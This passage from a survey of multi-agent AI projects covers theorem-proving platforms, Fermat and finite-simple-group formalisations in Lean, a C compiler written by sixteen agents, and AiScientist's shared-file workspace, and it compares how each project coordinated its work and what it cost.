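*Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes that platform, which stores the statement of each theorem separately from its proof. An agent facing a hard theorem can write a proof that relies on several smaller statements, even if nobody has proved them yet. Lean checks that the theorem follows from the smaller statements, which then become new tasks. The result is a directed graph without cycles, whose nodes are statements instead of agents. Agents use the graph to find open statements and choose what to attempt next, so no orchestrator has to pick the next agent.

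This removes much of the sequential dependence. Suppose one function in the date program counts days and calls another that recognises leap years. Once the agents know what the leap-year function will return, one can write the day counter before another has written the leap-year function. Ten agents can likewise work on a chain of ten theorems at once. In Mittal's tool task, agents can't work ahead like this because each node reveals the next. On the last evening of the Fermat run, the rest of the proof was complete within seconds of the last open statement being proved, because agents had already proved the steps that relied on it.

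A false statement is the main danger, because nobody can prove it and any proof that relies on it is useless. Agents usually checked one another's statements before trying to prove them, which caught several false ones early. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma after reasoning about a particular case, and another found the counterexample by computing that case. Chen, Lu and colleagues also let agents submit a proof that a statement is false, so the checker can expose mistakes in the plan as well as in proofs.

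Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Chen, Lu and colleagues cite an audit in which only about 43% of proved statements were faithful to the intended mathematics. On their platform, people check the goal, the definitions and the main milestones, and leave the rest to the agents. Intermediate statements don't need this check because they matter only if they help prove the ones people have checked. For Fermat's theorem, separate tools confirmed that the final statement was the intended one and rechecked the proof from scratch.

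Working in separate files led agents to duplicate work. After the run, Claude estimated that about two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeated one from another file word for word, and that about a fifth of all lines were copies. Agents had redeclared one basic lemma in more than 300 files. The shared graph listed the main theorems, but agents did not share the small lemmas inside each proof.

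The agents also estimated difficulty badly. On the morning of the fifth day, their plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of Mazur's theorem, and they finished it that evening. On the tenth day, a step they had expected to take weeks took two hours and sixteen minutes. An orchestrator relying on these estimates would have assigned many agents to the wrong work. The graph made bad estimates less harmful because any free agent could take up an open statement.

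Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician who leads a five-year project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, said people could learn little new mathematics from the result but a lot about what formalisation can now do (The Next Web, *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*).

### A thousand agents and a database

Anthropic later repeated the proof without Prove2Me and without a researcher directing the work. Barry Zhang, Tianyi Peng and colleagues report in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) that a lead agent and 999 helpers finished in 28.7 hours. The agents used a third as many output tokens as the August team, and their proof was a seventh as long.

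The lead had instructions to split the problem and assign the parts. The agents used a shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work. Each agent wrote its proofs in its own workspace and submitted them to a common repository, where a grader checked them. Software sent the lead 19 messages that gave the time left and encouraged it to keep going.

The speed-up is hard to attribute to any one change. The team had at least ten times as many agents as in August and finished about nine times faster, but it also ran on a newer model and started further along. Anthropic gave it a list of 60 statements (the theorem and 59 milestones), the definitions they use, and 47 lemmas that the August team had already proved. Choosing good milestones and definitions is much of the work of formalising a proof. The survey by Chen, Wang and Qu lists separating a model's contribution from that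 of the software around it as an open measurement problem, and both changed between these two runs.

The experiment did show that agents can coordinate through ordinary tools. However, more than half of the earlier runs with 100 agents on a single machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power, and the researchers had to stop or restart them.

### Finite simple groups in 24 days

A group is a collection of transformations that can be combined and reversed, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and mathematicians needed about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles to prove that their list of these groups was complete. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents that formalised the proof in 24 days, producing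 43.1 million lines of Lean.

People had a larger part in this project than in the Fermat runs. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, includes the blueprint that the agents received at the start, and the project credits 31 people. The finished proof has 100 milestones and 2.05 million declarations (named definitions and theorems).

The blueprint was not entirely reliable, because the published proofs contained mistakes. Most were small, such as typing errors and missing assumptions, but Axiom counts 34 noteworthy departures from the literature that the project had to resolve. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, where a team following the original plan would have got stuck and the formal proof takes a different route. Because Lean rejects arguments with gaps, the project found these faults in time to change course.

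### A compiler written by sixteen agents

Good tests can give a software project something close to a complete proof checker. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes how 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor, in early 2026. Carlini gave them the overall design and specified some details. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents, running Claude Opus 4.6, wrote 100,000 lines of Rust for just under $20,000. The compiler can build version 6.9 of the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, for three kinds of processor.

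The project had no orchestrator. Each agent worked in a loop. It picked a task, usually the next obvious one, and claimed it by writing a text file to the shared repository. It then did the work, merged its changes with the other agents' and removed the claim. If two agents claimed the same task, the version control software forced the second to choose another. Each new session started with no memory of earlier ones, so Carlini told the agents to keep progress notes in the repository.

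This worked while the compiler was failing many unrelated tests, because each agent could take a different one. It stopped working when the agents began to compile the Linux kernel. All 16 hit the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote one another's changes.

Carlini's solution was a new test harness that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the kernel ran, the agents' compiler had handled its files correctly. If it didn't, the harness could recompile some of those files with GCC to narrow down the fault. This let agents look for different bugs in different files at the same time. Some pairs of files failed only in combination, and finding them took a further technique.

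Among these projects, this is the clearest example of a team getting stuck on sequential dependence and then getting past it. The number of agents stayed the same, and it was Carlini, not the agents, who found a way to divide the problem. He could do this because he had a finished compiler to compare against, and few new software projects have such a reference.

Near the end of the project, new features often broke old ones, so Carlini added stricter automatic tests. The agents never got their compiler to generate small enough code for an early stage of starting Linux on x86 processors, so it calls GCC for that stage. The programs it compiles run more slowly than those GCC compiles with all optimisations turned off. According to *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026), Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

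### A research team that uses fifteen times the tokens

Web research is easier to divide among agents than building a compiler. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a product in which a lead agent makes a plan and sends several subagents to search in parallel. A team with Claude Opus 4 as lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research evaluation.

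Anthropic also reported that such teams use about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and single agents about four times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many tokens as one agent. The comparison didn't give the team and the single agent the same number of tokens, so it can't separate the benefit of searching in parallel from the benefit of using more tokens. The Finance Agent results of Kim and colleagues don't separate the two either.

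### Keeping plans and results in files

The projects so far all kept a shared record, but none tested what it contributed. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with AiScientist, a system that has up to 24 hours to reproduce a machine learning paper in code or to enter a machine learning competition. An orchestrator calls specialist agents that read the task, prioritize the work, write code and run experiments.

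The specialists keep their plans, logs and results as files in a shared workspace. A schema $\sigma$ defines the purpose of each file, which agents may read or write it, and how it may change. Agents can add entries to experiment logs but can't change or delete existing ones. When agents update a plan, the older versions remain available. Agents can overwrite short-lived notes that only control the next steps.

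From the workspace $W_t$, the system builds a short index of what exists, $m_t = \mathcal{M}(W_t; \sigma)$. The orchestrator chooses its next action, which may be a call to a specialist, from this index and its own brief context $c_t$:

$$a_t = \pi_0(c_t, m_t)$$

The specialist receives an instruction and the index, and opens only the files it needs. It then returns a short summary to the orchestrator and writes the details to the workspace. This addresses the problem with Puppeteer's task state, which either grows at every step or loses information. Later agents can also open the evidence behind a summary, whereas Magentic-One's ledger records the orchestrator's view of the work. Liu's note-writing agents similarly benefited from being able to reread the full record.

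In a competition to detect insults in online comments, AiScientist ran 74 rounds of experiments in 23 hours without human help. It raised its validation score from 0.903 to 0.982, where 1 is perfect. The score improved 18 times along the way, so later rounds could build on earlier ones.

PaperBench is a set of 20 papers to reproduce, and the score is the share of a detailed marking scheme that the code satisfies. BasicAgent and IterativeAgent are the benchmark's own single-agent loops. Costs are averages per paper.

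| System | Score, Gemini-3-Flash | Cost | Score, GLM-5 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BasicAgent | 19.3% | $6.25 | 22.6% | $4.90 |
| IterativeAgent | 20.6% | $27.44 | 22.4% | $54.90 |
| AiScientist | 30.5% | $15.67 | 33.7% | $12.20 |

AiScientist beat the better of the two single agents on every paper with both models. It cost less than IterativeAgent, as Chen, Chen and colleagues emphasise, but 2.5 times as much as BasicAgent. A larger budget alone probably doesn't explain its lead, though, because IterativeAgent cost far more than BasicAgent and did only about as well. This is better evidence for a team than most of the designers' own tests, although the single agents were simple.

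Without the shared files, the system with GLM-5 scored 6.41 points lower on PaperBench but still 4.74 points above the simple agent, so the files account for somewhat more than half of the lead. On the 22 competitions of MLE-Bench Lite, removing the files lowered the share that earned a medal by 31.82 percentage points, equivalent to seven competitions. The number of valid entries and bronze medals hardly changed, while silver and gold medals fell sharply. The files therefore seem to matter more for improving a solution over many rounds than for getting a first version to run.

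A single agent could keep the same files, so these drops measure the value of a good record, not of having several agents. The size of the drop also depends on what replaced the files. Agents in a system designed around the files have little besides short summaries to rely on when they lose them.

### What the finished projects had in common

| Project | Agents | Who set the order of work | Time | Human direction | Size or cost |
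|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat, August | Dozens | Agents, choosing from a shared graph | 11 days | The goal and occasional priorities | 6 billion output tokens |
| Fermat, November | 1,000 | A lead agent | 28.7 hours | Milestones and lemmas at the start | About 2 billion output tokens |
| Finite simple groups | Dozens | Axiom's staff, from a blueprint | 24 days | Throughout | 43.1 million lines |
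| C compiler | 16 | Each agent for itself | 2 weeks | Design, tests and special roles | Just under $20,000 |
| AiScientist | An orchestrator and specialists | The orchestrator | Up to 24 hours | None during the run | $12 to $16 per paper |

The order of work was set differently in almost every project, so no single kind of orchestrator explains their success. The agents' working conditions were more alike. The mathematicians had already divided the proofs into lemmas, and the compiler's tests divided much of that job into small failures to fix. A proof checker or a test suite evaluated each piece. All the agents could read a record that remained after any one conversation ended. When a piece turned out to be wrong, a person or an agent changed the plan.

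The systems in the method papers had only some of these conditions.

| Condition | AgentVerse | Puppeteer | Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work already divided at the start | No | No | No, the orchestrator writes a plan |
| Outside check on each piece | For code and the writing exercise | No, though some agents can run code | No |
| Record that later agents can read | Text carried between rounds | Outputs added to the task state | The orchestrator's ledgers |
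| Plan revised during the work | A new group after a failed round | The next agent depends on the latest state, but there is no separate plan | Yes, after repeated stalls |

Most of their test questions were too short to need all four conditions. AiScientist tested the effect of removing the record, but nobody has removed the other conditions one at a time from a long project, so it is unclear which matter most. Carlini's change to the kernel tests, which got 16 stuck agents making progress again, is a rough test of two conditions together, since it divided the work and gave each part its own check.

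Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) offers a possible reason why such structure helps. It reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools with clear inputs and outputs, and do worse as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. A theorem with a fixed statement, or a failing test, gives agents a clear result to deliver, whoever they work with.

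### Failed attempts and missing comparisons

Companies mostly publish projects that succeed, so these cases can't show how often long projects fail. The published failures appear in accounts of projects that later succeeded. Several attempts with capable agents failed before the Fermat proof. Earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any real large project. Chen, Wang and Qu acknowledge that their survey of long tasks under-represents industrial work that is never published as a paper, which probably includes most abandoned projects.

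The companies also have products to sell, and Carlini works for the company whose model he tested. This matters more for claims about speed, independence and cost than for the proofs, which outsiders can check more easily because anyone can run the checker.

AiScientist is the only case here with both a published cost and a single-agent control. Chen, Lu and colleagues cite a project in which a single coding agent formalised a body of topology in about 130,000 lines of Lean. That is a hundredth as long as the Fermat proof, but it shows that a long formal project doesn't always need a team.

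The Fermat proof needed a team, at least for speed. At an assumed 100 tokens per second, one agent would need almost two years to write its six billion tokens. It is less clear whether the compiler needed a team. Its 16 agents wrote 140 million output tokens, which one agent could write in about 16 days at the same speed, hardly longer than the project lasted. The agents must therefore have spent most of their time on other things, such as reading code and waiting for tests. A single agent would have had to do those things too, so it would have been slower, but perhaps by much less than a factor of 16. Carlini reports no run that would show how much slower.
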